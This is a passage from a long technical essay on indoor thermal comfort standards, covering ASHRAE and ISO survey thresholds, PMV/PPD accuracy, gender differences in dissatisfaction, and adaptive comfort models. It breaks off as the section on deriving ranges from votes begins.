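Whether a home counts as overheated can depend more on the rule than on the building. *Meta-analysis of Indoor Temperatures in New-build UK Housing* pooled temperature records from 60 low-energy homes. Under an older CIBSE rule, which allowed 5% of annual occupied hours above 25°C, 75% of the living rooms counted as overheated, compared with only 30% under a rule whose limit moves with the weather.

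The two allowances also add to each other, because the 20% limit on dissatisfied people applies only inside the comfort zone, not during the exceedance hours. If the office spent its 100 exceedance hours, the equivalent of twelve working days, at a PMV of +1.5, about half the staff would be dissatisfied with the heat during those hours. The PPD averaged over the year would rise only from 10% to 12%, so a manager who looked at the annual average would hardly notice the problem.

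### What counts as a satisfied vote

So far these percentages are mostly predictions. Measuring the actual share of dissatisfied occupants requires surveying them, and the result depends on which question they are asked.

ASHRAE describes two kinds of survey. In a point-in-time survey, people report how they feel at that moment, which can be on a scale of warmth, satisfaction, or preference (cooler, no change, warmer). In a satisfaction survey, people judge their conditions over a longer period, and ASHRAE recommends repeating it every six months or in each heating and cooling season. For a new building, ASHRAE suggests waiting about six months so that early problems with the building don't affect the results.

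The scales give very different results. In the database of field studies that Wang and colleagues also used, Li and colleagues count 48,399 "acceptable" votes out of 62,444 (78%), but only 43,256 out of 85,499 people (51%) wanted no change in temperature. The two groups overlap only partly, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, many people evidently accept a temperature they would change if they could.

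The number of replies also matters. Until 2026, ASHRAE required replies from 80% of people if the survey went to fewer than 20, at least 15 replies if it went to between 20 and 45, and more than 35% above that. These rules were replaced by the textbook sample-size formula for estimating a share to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. That margin is wide for a pass mark of 80%. With the 88 replies required from a thousand people, a building where only 75% are satisfied would still pass about one time in eight. The calculation also assumes that the people who reply are typical, but people who are cold may be more likely to answer.

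In December 2022, ASHRAE changed which votes count as satisfied. The satisfaction scale runs from -3 (very dissatisfied) to +3 (very satisfied). In the satisfaction survey, the old rule counted votes of -1 or higher as satisfied, which included people who were slightly dissatisfied. The new rule counts only votes of +1 or higher. In point-in-time surveys, the satisfaction cut-off rose from 0 to +1, while the cut-off on the scale of warmth stayed at ±1.5.

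Suppose all thirty people in the office answer the satisfaction survey:

| Vote | People | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 5 | satisfied | satisfied |
| +2 | 9 | satisfied | satisfied |
| +1 | 6 | satisfied | satisfied |
| 0 | 5 | satisfied | not counted as satisfied |
| -1 | 2 | satisfied | dissatisfied |
| -2 | 2 | dissatisfied | dissatisfied |
| -3 | 1 | dissatisfied | dissatisfied |
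| **Share satisfied** | | **27 of 30 (90%)** | **20 of 30 (67%)** |

The office passes easily under the old rule and fails badly under the new one, although nobody has changed their mind and the threshold is still 80%. Only five people, or 17%, are dissatisfied under the new rule, but the office fails because the five neutral people are counted in the total and not among the satisfied. "At least 80% satisfied" is therefore stricter than "at most 20% dissatisfied", though people often treat the two as the same.

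The same amendment replaced the word "acceptable" with "satisfactory" throughout the standard. ASHRAE calls the words synonyms, but they probably aren't to people filling in a survey, who can find a room acceptable without being satisfied with it. The amendment's foreword mentions the new word and the updated surveys, but not the new cut-offs. The PPD still counts only votes at least 2 points from neutral as dissatisfied, so a person who is slightly cool and mildly unhappy about it counts as dissatisfied in the survey but not in the designer's formula.

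### A different six people each day, or the same six

In the office of thirty, 20% is six people uncomfortable each day, or 1,500 person-days of discomfort over a year of 250 working days. If the discomfort falls on people at random, each person is uncomfortable about 50 days a year, or one day a week. If it always falls on the same six, they are uncomfortable every working day and the other 24 never are.

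A point-in-time survey gives 80% in both cases. A satisfaction survey might distinguish them, since a person who is cold one day a week may still be satisfied overall. But neither the PPD nor the 80% threshold depends on how the discomfort is distributed.

The second case is closer to the truth. Fanger's repeated tests found that people's preferred temperatures changed little from day to day, so someone who is cold in a given room on Monday will probably be cold there on Thursday. The largest survey evidence comes from *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort* (Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues, 2021), which analysed 38,851 replies collected from 435 American office buildings between 2000 and 2019. Of the respondents, 38% were dissatisfied with the temperature, almost double the allowance. Most of the dissatisfied gave the same answer about summer and winter, and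 many of them were cold all year.

Nearly two-thirds of the dissatisfied were women. The odds of a woman being dissatisfied were 1.8 times those of a man, and men made only 24% of the complaints about cold offices in summer. Women were also more likely to report that the temperature interfered with their work (42% did). About a third of the dissatisfied men blamed too little air movement, and about a third of the dissatisfied women blamed too much, so a fan that helped one group would have bothered the other.

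### Is the formula wrong about women?

One explanation is that the standards use the wrong metabolic rate for women. Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt (2015), in *Energy consumption in buildings and female thermal demand*, argued that the standard values describe an average man and may overestimate women's heat production by up to 35%. They measured 16 women doing light office work in a respiration chamber, a sealed room where researchers calculate heat production from the air a person breathes. The women's rates were about 20 to 32% below the standard values, according to *Researchers suggest office thermostat settings biased against women* (2015), a news report on the study. Under ASHRAE's rule of thumb, using those lower rates for desk work would raise the comfort zone by 1 to 2°C.

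The engineers behind the standards disagreed strongly. Building Design + Construction's *Difference in male-female thermal comfort is due to clothing, ASHRAE says* quotes Olesen, a former chair of the Standard 55 committee, as saying that the original research used more than 1,000 subjects, half of them women. Olesen's own article reports that in experiments by Nevins and Fanger, 488 men preferred 25.4°C on average and 488 women preferred 25.8°C, in the same clothes and at the same activity. In a later experiment with 32 of each, the difference was only 0.1°C. Women produced less heat, but they also had slightly cooler skin and lost less heat through evaporation, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

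Olesen also objects that Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt measured no men and compared their 16 women with a standard man from the literature. Even the sympathetic news report cites van Hoof's warning that the sample was too small. The report suggested that women may prefer about 24°C and men about 21°C, a gap roughly ten times the one Wang and colleagues found in the field.

Metabolic rate is the first term in the heat balance of ISO 7730, so Olesen is wrong to write that it only stands for a type of activity and isn't an input to a heat balance. The votes are much better evidence. If men and women doing the same task voted for nearly the same temperature, an error in the tabulated metabolic rates matters less, because the model has to reproduce those votes. The error could still matter for clothes and activities that the experiments didn't cover.

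Sources disagree about why many more women than men are dissatisfied when their preferred temperatures are so similar. ASHRAE's *Thermal Comfort Mythbusters* attributes the difference mainly to clothing choices and dress codes, since people in heavier clothes want cooler rooms. Olesen adds that women adapt their clothes to summer while men still wear suits and ties. Parkinson and colleagues doubt this explanation because they found little evidence in the literature that men and women dress very differently in summer offices, and inflexible clothing policy was the reason for dissatisfaction that men and women each gave least often.

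Overcooling is a better explanation. Olesen cites a study of 100 office buildings in which the average temperature was 22.9°C in summer and 23.4°C in winter. The summer average is just below the Category II range, and it is lower than the winter average even though people wear lighter clothes in summer. Wang and colleagues found that women's votes change more with each degree than men's do. A meta-analysis that Olesen cites also found that women are more sensitive to departures from the best temperature, especially when it is too cool.

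Suppose men and women have the same neutral temperature, but each degree changes the average vote by 0.2 points for men and 0.3 for women, with a standard deviation of one point in both groups. At the neutral temperature, 7% of each group are too cold. Three degrees below that, 18% of the men and 27% of the women are too cold. Even when both groups have the same neutral temperature, a wrong setpoint can therefore leave a larger share of one group dissatisfied.

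Parkinson and colleagues' data can't prove this, because their survey recorded no temperatures, the buildings weren't a random sample, and 45% of the replies came from California. To check the result, they collected 16,791 tweets about cold offices. Where they could infer the writer's sex from a name, 66% of the tweets came from women, who made up an estimated 55% of American Twitter users. But they searched only for words like "cold" and "freezing", so the tweets can't show how many people were too hot. The argument that buildings are overcooled rests on both the survey and the measured summer temperatures.

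When people share a thermostat, discussing it doesn't necessarily correct an imbalance in who is uncomfortable. *Thermostat wars?* (Sintov, White and Walpole, 2019), a study of households, found that women were uncomfortable more often than men. Men were more likely to report that thermostat discussions ended in agreement or compromise, while women were marginally more likely to report conflict.

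### Naming the people a design will fail

ASHRAE doesn't limit how unevenly discomfort may be spread among occupants, but if a design doesn't meet the requirements for "some known set of occupants", the designer has to identify them. The explanatory appendix says that differences in clothing and activity sometimes make it impossible to satisfy everyone.

Suppose the six coldest people in the office are receptionists who sit by the entrance in a light uniform. The other 24 are comfortable, so a survey would find 80% satisfied. But the designer knows about the uniform and the door, so can't count the receptionists as part of the tolerated 20%. The design documents have to list them as people without satisfactory conditions. The client can then move the desks, change the uniform or buy heaters, and if it does none of these, there is a record that it was told about the problem.

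The rule requires the designer to identify these people but not to help them. It also covers only what the designer knows in advance, which is mostly clothing, activity and location. A floor plan doesn't show which of two people in the same clothes will feel colder, so the manager needs to survey people after they move in. Anonymous surveys like those Parkinson and colleagues used can't link one person's replies from separate surveys. If each person chooses a code and adds it to every reply, two surveys can show whether the six who were cold in January are the same six who are cold in July.

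## Letting the acceptable range depend on weather and personal control

Once a designer has set the occupants' clothing and activity, a comfort zone based on PMV doesn't change with the weather. Suppose the office of thirty moves to a building with windows that open and no air conditioning, in a city where summer temperatures outdoors average 25°C. The usual summer range for an office is 23 to 26°C. On many afternoons the room will reach 28°C, where the PMV is about +1.2 and the PPD formula predicts that a third of the staff will be dissatisfied. A designer who trusted this prediction would install air conditioning.

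Field researchers kept finding that people in such buildings were more comfortable than the formula predicted. In 1975 Humphreys reviewed 36 field studies from around the world and found people comfortable at indoor temperatures spanning more than 13°C. Richard de Dear later became one of the main critics of a fixed comfort zone. He recalls in Buildings & Cities that when he began his doctorate, the accepted definition of comfort as a state of mind seemed to him to be about psychology, yet mechanical engineers dominated the field.

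### 21,000 votes from 160 buildings

The early field studies used different instruments and different ways of estimating clothing, so it was hard to tell whether the formula or the data were wrong. De Dear and Brager (1998) went back to the raw data for ASHRAE research project RP-884, described in *Developing an adaptive model of thermal comfort and preference*. They collected nearly 21,000 sets of votes and measurements from 160 buildings on four continents, in places as different as Bangkok, Athens and Montreal. They converted every clothing estimate to one method, added 0.15 clo for the insulation of an office chair, and recalculated every PMV with the same software.

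They treated each building as one data point. Within a building, they sorted the votes into half-degree bins of operative temperature and fitted a straight line to the bins' average votes. The line crosses zero at the building's neutral temperature, and its slope shows how sensitive the occupants were to each degree. To get an acceptable range, they used Fanger's relation between average votes and dissatisfaction, under which 80% of people are satisfied while the average vote is within 0.85 points of neutral, and 90% while it is within 0.5.

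They then compared centrally air-conditioned buildings, where individuals had little or no control, with naturally ventilated buildings, where people could at least open a window:

| | Air-conditioned | Naturally ventilated |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings analysed for sensitivity | 109 | 44 |
| Buildings with a statistically significant line | 63 | 36 |
| Change in average vote per °C | 0.51 | 0.27 |
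| Neutral temperatures across buildings | 21–25°C | 20–27°C |
| Width of the range for 80% satisfied | 4.1°C | 6.9°C |
| Width of the range for 90% satisfied | 2.4°C | 4.9°C |

People in the naturally ventilated buildings were about half as sensitive to temperature changes indoors, and their neutral temperature rose more than twice as much with each degree of warming outdoors. A fixed comfort zone was therefore too narrow for them and centered on the wrong temperature.

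The difference in sensitivity may be somewhat exaggerated. De Dear and Brager left out buildings whose line was not statistically significant, which removed 42% of the air-conditioned buildings but only 18% of the others. A shallow slope is more likely to fail that test, especially where the temperature hardly varies, so the air-conditioned buildings that remained probably had unusually sensitive occupants. Their slope of 0.51 is also well above the 0.2 to 0.35 points per degree that the PMV formula gives for office work.

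### What behaviour explains, and what is left over

Some of this adaptation is ordinary behaviour, which the PMV model already takes into account. In the naturally ventilated buildings, average clothing insulation fell by 0.1 clo for every 2°C rise in indoor temperature, less than half the reduction needed to keep people neutral according to the PMV model. Air speeds also rose above 0.2 metres per second once rooms passed 26°C.

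To find out how much these adjustments explained, de Dear and Brager put each building's average clothing, activity, humidity and air speed into the PMV model and solved for the temperature at which it predicted a neutral vote. They compared these predictions with the temperatures people actually found comfortable. For the air-conditioned buildings, they first corrected for people's preference to be about a degree warmer than neutral in cold climates and about a degree cooler in hot climates.

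In the air-conditioned buildings, the predicted and observed lines were a tenth of a degree apart. The comfortable temperature varied by less than 2°C across outdoor climates spanning about 40°C, and changes in clothing and air speed accounted for all of that variation. So the PMV worked well in the kind of building Fanger had designed it for. In the naturally ventilated buildings, the observed line was almost twice as steep as the predicted one, so changes in clothing and air speed explained only about half of the effect of climate.

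The other half could come from physical acclimatization or from expectation. Fanger had let winter swimmers, cold-store workers and long-term residents of the tropics choose the temperature of a climate chamber, and all three groups chose about the same temperature. De Dear had repeated the tropical experiment with students in Singapore and got a similar result. De Dear and Brager therefore ruled out acclimatization and attributed the remaining half to expectation, meaning that people mind a warm office less in a warm month because they expect it.

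This is an argument by elimination, and people voted on sensation, acceptability and preference, not on what they expected. The unexplained remainder would also include the effects of any other difference between the two kinds of building, such as a feeling of being in control. The finding that the fixed zone fails in naturally ventilated buildings is much better supported than the explanation for it.

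### The formula

ASHRAE turned the results for naturally ventilated buildings into a second way of complying with Standard 55, the adaptive model:

comfort temperature = 0.31 × T_out + 17.8°C

T_out is the average outdoor temperature over the previous 7 to 30 days. The acceptable range extends 3.5°C on either side of the comfort temperature for 80% satisfaction and 2.5°C for 90%. Averaging over past days makes sense because people dress for recent weather. A study that de Dear and Brager cite found that clothing depended more on recent outdoor temperatures than on that day's outdoor temperature or the indoor temperature.

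For the office's new city, 0.31 × 25 + 17.8 is 25.55°C, so the acceptable range runs from 22.05 to 29.05°C, and the afternoon at 28°C now falls within it.

The formula agrees with the study's results. ASHRAE allows its use for average outdoor temperatures from 10 to 33.5°C. Over that range, the comfort temperature rises from 20.9 to 28.2°C, close to the 20 to 27°C in the table. The 3.5°C is half of 6.9°C, rounded up.

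The 2.5°C for 90% satisfaction is doubtful. Each building's two ranges come from the same straight line, the wider measured at 0.85 points and the narrower at 0.5, so the narrower range should be 59% as wide as the other. This holds for the air-conditioned buildings, but for the naturally ventilated ones the table gives 4.9°C instead of 4.1°C. De Dear and Brager also write that both ranges were about 70% wider than in the air-conditioned buildings, which fits 4.1°C but not 4.9°C. Unless the two ranges were averaged over different buildings, the 90% limits should be about 2°C either side.

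The "80%" also means something different here. The PMV method allows 10% of occupants to be too warm or too cool overall and reserves another 10% for local discomfort, whereas the adaptive range allows the full 20% to be too warm or too cool overall. ASHRAE says its chart already accounts for local discomfort in typical buildings, since the data came from real ones, and it requires no separate check. Even so, part of the adaptive range's extra width comes from this looser definition rather than from more tolerant occupants.

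### The same 28.5°C can pass or fail

Designers can use the adaptive model only if the outdoor temperature is within set limits, the occupants control the openings, their activity is between 1.0 and 1.5 met, and they are free to vary their clothing at least between 0.5 and 1.0 clo. An office that requires a suit and tie doesn't qualify, because the acceptable temperature range depends on people being able to take off the jacket.

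Heating and mechanical cooling must also be off. Until 2020, a building with air conditioning installed couldn't use the adaptive model, even in months when the system was off. ASHRAE (2020) removed that restriction but kept the ban on running the cooling to reach the adaptive range. If the office installs air conditioning, a room at 28.5°C passes while the windows are open and the cooling is off. If the manager closes the windows and sets the cooling to hold 28.5°C, the PMV method applies and the same temperature fails.

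This follows the evidence. The votes that support 29°C came from people who could open their windows, while votes from sealed buildings support a much narrower range.

The designer also has to show that the conditions hold. When a design uses the adaptive model, ASHRAE (2023) requires the designer to state which periods of the year the model is used for and the average outdoor temperature for each. The designer must also confirm that heating and cooling are off and that people can change their clothes, and must predict the range of indoor temperatures, including the effect of sunlight. However, the designer doesn't have to estimate what people will wear.

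### Europe's line is a degree and a half warmer

The European adaptive model has the same form, with a comfort temperature of 0.33 × T_rm + 18.8°C, where T_rm is a running mean of outdoor temperature that gives recent days more weight. Carlucci and colleagues report that the European model is based on about 1,500 sets of data from 26 field studies in five European countries, while the American formula is based on about 9,000 of the 21,000 sets in RP-884.

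A technical report that ISO published in March 2026 lists the limits side by side. ISO 17772-1, an international standard that uses the European formula, has three categories, which extend 2, 3 and 4°C either side of the comfort temperature. The table compares the middle category with ASHRAE's 80% range, treating the two outdoor averages as equal:

| Outdoor average | ASHRAE, 80% | ISO 17772-1, Category II |
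|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 20.5–27.5°C | 22.4–28.4°C |
| 25°C | 22.1–29.1°C | 24.1–30.1°C |
| 30°C | 23.6–30.6°C | 25.7–31.7°C |

At an outdoor average of 25°C, a room at 29.5°C fails under ASHRAE but passes under ISO 17772-1, while a room at 23°C passes under ASHRAE but fails under ISO 17772-1. Both standards are serious attempts to describe what people accept, so their disagreement roughly shows how precisely anyone knows the limits of the acceptable range.

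The European category widths also allow more discomfort than they might seem to. Carlucci and colleagues reproduce a formula by Nicol and others for the share of people who feel warm or hot when a room is ΔT degrees above the European comfort temperature. The share is eˣ / (1 + eˣ), where x = 0.4734 × ΔT − 2.607. It is 7% at the comfort temperature and 16%, 23% and 33% at the warm limits of the three categories.

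Part of the disagreement may come from the method. With small samples, researchers can't fit a reliable line for each building, so they assume a sensitivity G, in points per degree. To calculate the neutral temperature from each vote, they divide the vote by G and subtract the result from the room temperature. If someone votes "slightly warm" (+1) at 28°C, their calculated neutral temperature is 26°C if G is 0.5, but 24°C if G is 0.25. ISO notes that researchers still disagree about the value of G and whether it is constant.

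ISO's report describes two other approaches, both of which keep the heat balance. The adaptive PMV, which a Chinese national standard uses, is PMV / (1 + λ × PMV), where λ is a coefficient for how far people have adapted. With λ = 0.66, one of ISO's illustrative values, a room with a PMV of +0.7 has an adaptive PMV of +0.48, which is within the half-point limit. In cold rooms λ has to be negative, because a positive value would give a colder prediction than the PMV. The adaptive thermal heat balance model represents behavioural, physiological and psychological adaptation separately.

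These models are meant to fix two weaknesses that ISO identifies in the simple formulas, which ignore other indoor conditions and don't distinguish between the kinds of adaptation. If a new dress code stops people from changing their clothes, the simple formula gives the same range as before, and only the written conditions of use prevent a designer from relying on it. A model with separate terms for the kinds of adaptation could in principle give a narrower range, but it needs more coefficients, which someone has to estimate from field data.

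### Writing control into the specification

ASHRAE also makes the acceptable range depend on personal control in the PMV method. Its chart of air speeds and temperatures has two zones, one for air movement that the occupants control and a smaller one for air movement they don't. A designer who installs a ceiling fan can therefore claim a wider range if the occupants control it. The designer must document the equipment and how people operate it.

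In naturally ventilated rooms, increasing the air speed from 0.3 to 0.6 metres per second raises the upper temperature limit by 1.2°C, provided the room is above 25°C and people are sitting or moving little. In the office's new city, this moves the limit from about 29°C to just over 30°C.

ASHRAE also requires the designer to record a control classification level for every distinct space, whichever method they use. The record must state which factors people can change, how, and by how much. The level doesn't alter the PMV limit of ±0.5, but it lets the client distinguish between two rooms with the same predicted vote when people can adjust the conditions in only one of them.

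The evidence that control matters is consistent, but most of it is correlational. De Dear and Brager cite a 1990 study in which perceived control was one of the strongest predictors of comfort in offices, and a later one in which office workers who felt more in control were more satisfied. Their own comparison can't isolate the effect of control, since the naturally ventilated buildings differed in many ways besides their windows.

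Personal control should help even if it has no psychological effect, because a device such as a desk fan lets one person cool down without chilling anyone else. A shared window is less useful because, in an office of thirty, the person beside it decides when to open it and the person in the next seat gets the draught. Both count as occupants of a naturally ventilated space, so a specification based only on whether the windows can be opened may overstate how much control most people have.

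### When people expect what they are given

If buildings shape people's expectations, and expectations affect comfort, then a survey of what people find acceptable partly measures what buildings have been providing. De Dear and Brager saw this in the air-conditioned buildings they studied, where occupants were well adapted to the 22 to 24°C they were given and intolerant of other temperatures.

About twenty years later, de Dear and others repeated the analysis on a much larger database, using the average indoor temperature instead of the outdoor one. In the REHVA interview *Alliesthesia is used to differentiate thermal pleasure from thermal neutrality and acceptability*, de Dear reports that the relationship was even stronger than with outdoor temperature, across air-conditioned, naturally ventilated and mixed buildings. De Dear concludes that the temperatures people live with indoors drive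 their expectations.

That conclusion is plausible, but the correlation alone doesn't establish it. Managers also adjust buildings to suit the occupants, which would produce the same correlation with the cause reversed. And researchers calculate a neutral temperature from votes cast near the building's average temperature, so the two temperatures tend to move together anyway.

Differences in heating that residents didn't choose make better evidence. In China, district heating keeps northern homes much warmer in winter than southern ones. In *The dynamics of thermal comfort expectations*, Luo, de Dear and colleagues surveyed people from both regions to test whether long exposure to mild indoor conditions changes what they expect. They concluded that expectations rise easily when people get used to comfortable rooms and are much harder to lower again. The survey can't rule out other differences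 between the groups, but it doesn't depend on a calculated neutral temperature.

Research cited in an ASHRAE committee brief on changing thermal environments suggests that long exposure to constant, moderate conditions may also weaken people's ability to cope with heat and cold.

Suppose a company cools its offices to 22°C every summer. After some years, many of the staff are used to it, and a survey finds that they like 22°C and dislike 26°C. A committee then uses those votes to set an acceptable range of 20 to 24°C. Designers size the cooling equipment for that range, and the next generation of office workers gets used to it too. The survey was accurate, but the range now preserves a habit that began with the choice of a thermostat setting. If Luo and colleagues are right, the range will also tend to get stricter over time.

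People adapt only partly to the temperatures they're given, which limits this problem. In the American offices that Parkinson and colleagues surveyed, many people were cold all year, so years of overcooling hadn't taught everyone to like it. In RP-884, the correlation between neutral and average indoor temperatures was only about 0.5 to 0.6, which leaves room for preferences that don't follow the thermostat.

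ASHRAE's formula depends on the outdoor temperature, which no building manager can change. If a committee replaced outdoor temperature with the building's own average temperature because that predicts occupants' votes better, a manager who overcooled the building would lower its acceptable range, and the overcooling would comply. Outdoor temperature is therefore safer to write into a rule, even though it is the weaker predictor. The formula's coefficients still come from people whose buildings had shaped their expectations.

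A committee could also widen the range and wait for expectations to follow. Until they do, a person used to 23°C who has to work at 27°C will be uncomfortable, and the wait is longer when expectations are hard to lower. De Dear and Brager proposed testing this by letting setpoints in air-conditioned buildings drift with the weather, beyond the usual 22 to 24°C, and observing how people responded. They left open how far people would adapt in a building where nobody can open a window. Until somebody knows, it is safer to give people fans or openable windows first, then raise the setpoint in small steps while checking how often people override it.

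## Testing the written range against the votes of people in real buildings

A committee can derive a comfort zone from laboratory votes and a formula, but only the votes of people in occupied buildings can show whether it works. Each vote needs measurements from the same room at the same moment, or nobody can tell whether the room was inside the zone.

### A hundred thousand votes, each with measurements

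The largest collection of this kind is the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, which Wang and colleagues used to compare men and women. Földváry Ličina, Cheung and colleagues (2018) describe how they built it in *Development of the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II*. They accepted a study only if the researchers had worked in real buildings instead of climate chambers, had measured the room and questioned the occupants at the same time, and had published their results. The researchers also had to supply their raw files with a key to the codes. The team then plotted each variable to find impossible values, checked the files against the publications, and recalculated every PMV with one program.

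This produced 81,846 new sets of votes and measurements, to which the team added 25,617 from RP-884, the project behind the adaptive model. Two-thirds of the new sets come from offices. Coverage is uneven. One British study supplied a quarter of the new sets, while all of Africa supplied under 3%. Many sets also lack some variables, and only about 57,000 have both a sensation vote and a PMV.

The accuracy of the PMVs also depends on their inputs. Almost all field researchers look up activity levels in a table, as designers do, because measuring them takes special equipment. The database therefore tests the formula together with the rough estimates that people normally feed into it.

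### Class A rooms do no better

Li and colleagues sorted the records by the PMV at the moment of the vote and counted satisfied people in each of the three classes (PMV within 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 of neutral). Because few field studies ask about satisfaction directly, they used four other questions as substitutes:

| Vote counted as satisfied | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable" | 77.7% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
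| Sensation from -1 to +1 | 79.0% | 78.6% | 78.2% |
| Preference for "no change" | 53.3% | 53.3% | 52.8% |
| Comfort of 3.5 or more on a scale from 1 to 6 | 81.4% | 80.8% | 80.6% |

They found no significant difference between the classes on any of the four. Widening the limit from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered satisfaction by only about one percentage point. They contrast this with the standards, in which predicted dissatisfaction rises by 9 points, from 6% in class A to 15% in class C.

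That comparison exaggerates the gap. The 6% and 15% apply at the edges of the classes, but the percentages in the table are averages over whole classes, and class C includes every room in A and B. If the PPD formula were exactly right, average satisfaction would fall only about two and a half points from A to C. Observed acceptability fell 0.9 points.

A fairer comparison separates the classes into bands that don't overlap. Calculated from the published counts, acceptability was 77.7% within class A, about 77% between the limits of A and B, and about 75% between the limits of B and C. Acceptability was therefore about 3 points lower in the outermost band than in class A, less than half the drop of about 7 points that the formula predicts.

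The formula has a bigger problem at the bottom of the curve, where it predicts that 5% of people will be dissatisfied at the best setting, but Li and colleagues found about 20%. In class A, 22% of people called conditions unacceptable, and nearly half wanted a different temperature.

Arens, Humphreys and colleagues (2010) had already reached the same conclusion about the classes in *Are 'class A' temperature requirements realistic or desirable?* They analysed three databases and found that class A gave occupants no more satisfaction than B or C, and that B and C differed little. Both studies used votes from RP-884, so they aren't independent.

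Both also have a limitation for anyone choosing a building's class, because each record covers only one moment. A vote counts towards class A if the PMV was near zero when the person answered, even if it drifted widely for the rest of the day. The data therefore show that being close to neutral brings little benefit, but they don't directly test whether keeping a building there does. Occupants of tightly controlled buildings may also have become harder to please, as Luo and colleagues' work on expectations suggests. This would hide some of the benefit of tight control, although an owner who pays for it wouldn't see that benefit either.

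### Where the error enters

The flat curve could mean that people don't much mind being warm or cool, or that the PMV poorly predicts who is warm or cool. In *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*, Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues (2019) used the same database to distinguish between these explanations. They grouped people first by how warm they said they were, and then by how warm the model predicted they would be.

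The PPD formula worked well when applied to people's own votes. Among people who felt neutral, the share who found conditions unacceptable was within a percentage point of the predicted 5%. For people who felt slightly warm or slightly cool, the formula was off by 3 and 8 points. It overestimated dissatisfaction only among people who felt hotter or colder than that. However, when the PMV predicted a neutral vote, about 25% of people found conditions unacceptable. So people mind being hot or cold roughly as much as Fanger thought, and most of the error comes from the PMV.

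Errors of this kind flatten the curve of actual dissatisfaction against predicted vote. Suppose the model predicts exactly neutral for four rooms whose true average votes are -1, 0, 0 and +1. The PPD formula gives 26%, 5%, 5% and 26% dissatisfied, an average of 15.5% where the designer expected 5%. Some of the rooms that the model places at the edge of class C are also really neutral, which lowers the dissatisfaction measured there. Tightening the PMV limit then mostly selects rooms whose inputs happened to give a prediction near zero.

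### Right one time in three

Cheung and colleagues also found that the PMV, rounded to the nearest of the seven points, matched the person's vote 34% of the time. *On the accuracy of ASHRAE and ISO PMV models* (Tartarini and Schiavon, 2025) repeated the test for the original formula in ISO 7730 and the modified version in ASHRAE's 2023 standard, which differ mainly in how they treat moving air. Each matched the vote about a third of the time. ASHRAE's version, though more complicated, was no more accurate and had a larger bias at higher air speeds.

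About 42% of all the votes in the database are neutral, so always guessing "neutral" would have been right more often than the PMV. When the PMV predicts neutral, 43% of people vote neutral, so these predictions are barely more accurate than that guess. Cheung and colleagues also built a model from air temperature alone, and it predicted the votes better than the PMV.

Defenders of the PMV reply, with good reason, that Fanger designed it to predict the average vote of a large group, so individual votes are the wrong test. If the votes in a room follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, even someone who knew the exact average could predict the right category for at most 38% of the people. The PMV's 34% is close to that maximum.

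But the model also gets group averages wrong. Cheung and colleagues averaged the votes of everyone for whom the model made the same prediction, and fitted a line:

average vote = 0.41 × PMV + 0.16

At a predicted average vote of 0, the observed average is +0.16, which is close. At a predicted +2 ("warm"), the observed average is about +1 ("slightly warm"), and at a predicted -2 it is about -0.7. If the model were right, the slope of observed against predicted votes would be 1. It was 0.53 in air-conditioned buildings and 0.37 in naturally ventilated ones. The model did better in air-conditioned buildings, which it was meant for, but even there it exaggerated how far votes were from neutral by nearly a factor of two. De Dear and Brager had found the model accurate in air-conditioned buildings, but they tested whether it gave the right neutral temperature, and the two studies agree near neutral.

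Bad estimates of clothing and activity would flatten this line too, so a slope of 0.41 doesn't prove that Fanger's heat balance is wrong. But a designer has to make the same estimates, so the predictions can be wrong in practice even if the heat balance is right.

Tartarini and Schiavon propose using the PMV only between -0.5 and +0.5. Within that range, it can indicate whether a large group is likely to find a room neutral. Outside it, they argue, the PMV shows only whether people will be on the warm or cool side, without distinguishing "slightly warm" from "hot". They also want the standards to state how many people make a large group, since designers currently use the PMV for rooms with one occupant.

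The proposal fits the evidence, but it would rule out the outer part of class C, along with calculations like the one that predicted a third of the staff would be dissatisfied in an office at 28°C with a PMV of +1.2. The PMV would become a pass-or-fail test of whether a room is near neutral. Finding out how bad a failing room was would require asking the people in it.

### Four questions, four answers

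What people say depends on the question, and the four questions in the database measure different things:

- A sensation vote describes how warm a person feels. It doesn't indicate whether they like it.
- A preference vote compares the room with what the person would choose.
- An acceptability vote shows whether the person will put up with the room.
- A comfort vote is an overall judgement, from very uncomfortable to very comfortable.

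Researchers usually follow Fanger in counting people who feel slightly warm or slightly cool as satisfied. But Tartarini and Schiavon found that 68% of the people who felt slightly warm wanted to be cooler, and 54% of those who felt slightly cool wanted to be warmer.

Suppose the votes in the office of thirty follow the proportions in the database. Twelve people feel neutral, six slightly warm and five slightly cool, and the other seven feel warmer or cooler than that. By the usual rule, 23 people (77%) are satisfied. But four of the six who are slightly warm want it cooler, and about three of the five who are slightly cool want it warmer. Excluding them leaves 16 people (53%), the same share who wanted no change in Li and colleagues' table. Whether the building nearly meets its 80% target or satisfies only about half its occupants depends mostly on how researchers count people who are one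 point from neutral.

Li and colleagues found that acceptability came out slightly below sensation and comfort, though they had expected it to be the most lenient of the four measures because people tolerate more than they would choose. They suggest that people may not see the steps on the sensation scale as equal, and that the words differ between languages. *Are we adequately accounting for human factors* (2025) likewise treats the votes as ordinal data, which have an order but no fixed distance between them, and argues against seeking a single answer that fits everyone. If the votes are ordinal, their average is a rough summary, because averaging treats the step from neutral to slightly warm as equal to the step from warm to hot.

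Li and colleagues recommend asking about acceptability to check compliance, because the standards are meant to ensure acceptable conditions, and asking about preference to control a building. Tartarini and Schiavon also favour asking about preference, because the answer shows the operator whether to raise or lower the temperature. A vote of "slightly warm" doesn't show this, since a third of the people who cast it don't want the room cooler.

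Long-term satisfaction is harder still to achieve. Karmann, Schiavon and Arens (2018), in *Percentage of commercial buildings showing at least 80% occupant satisfied*, analysed surveys of 52,980 people in 351 offices, mostly in North America. They found that 38% were satisfied with the temperature, 19% were neutral and 43% were dissatisfied. If satisfaction starts at "slightly satisfied", as it has under ASHRAE's rule since December 2022, 2% of the buildings reach 80% satisfaction. If neutral people also count, 8% do. If slightly dissatisfied people count too, the figure is 33% in the paper's conclusions, though one sentence in its results gives 22%. The edition of Standard 55 in force at the time set no pass mark for surveys of this kind, so these buildings weren't breaking a rule. If almost no building can reach a target, we learn little about a particular building from its failure to reach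 it.

### Two ways to get a range from votes

If the PMV is unreliable, a committee could skip it and derive the acceptable temperatures directly from votes. Li and colleagues tried two methods.

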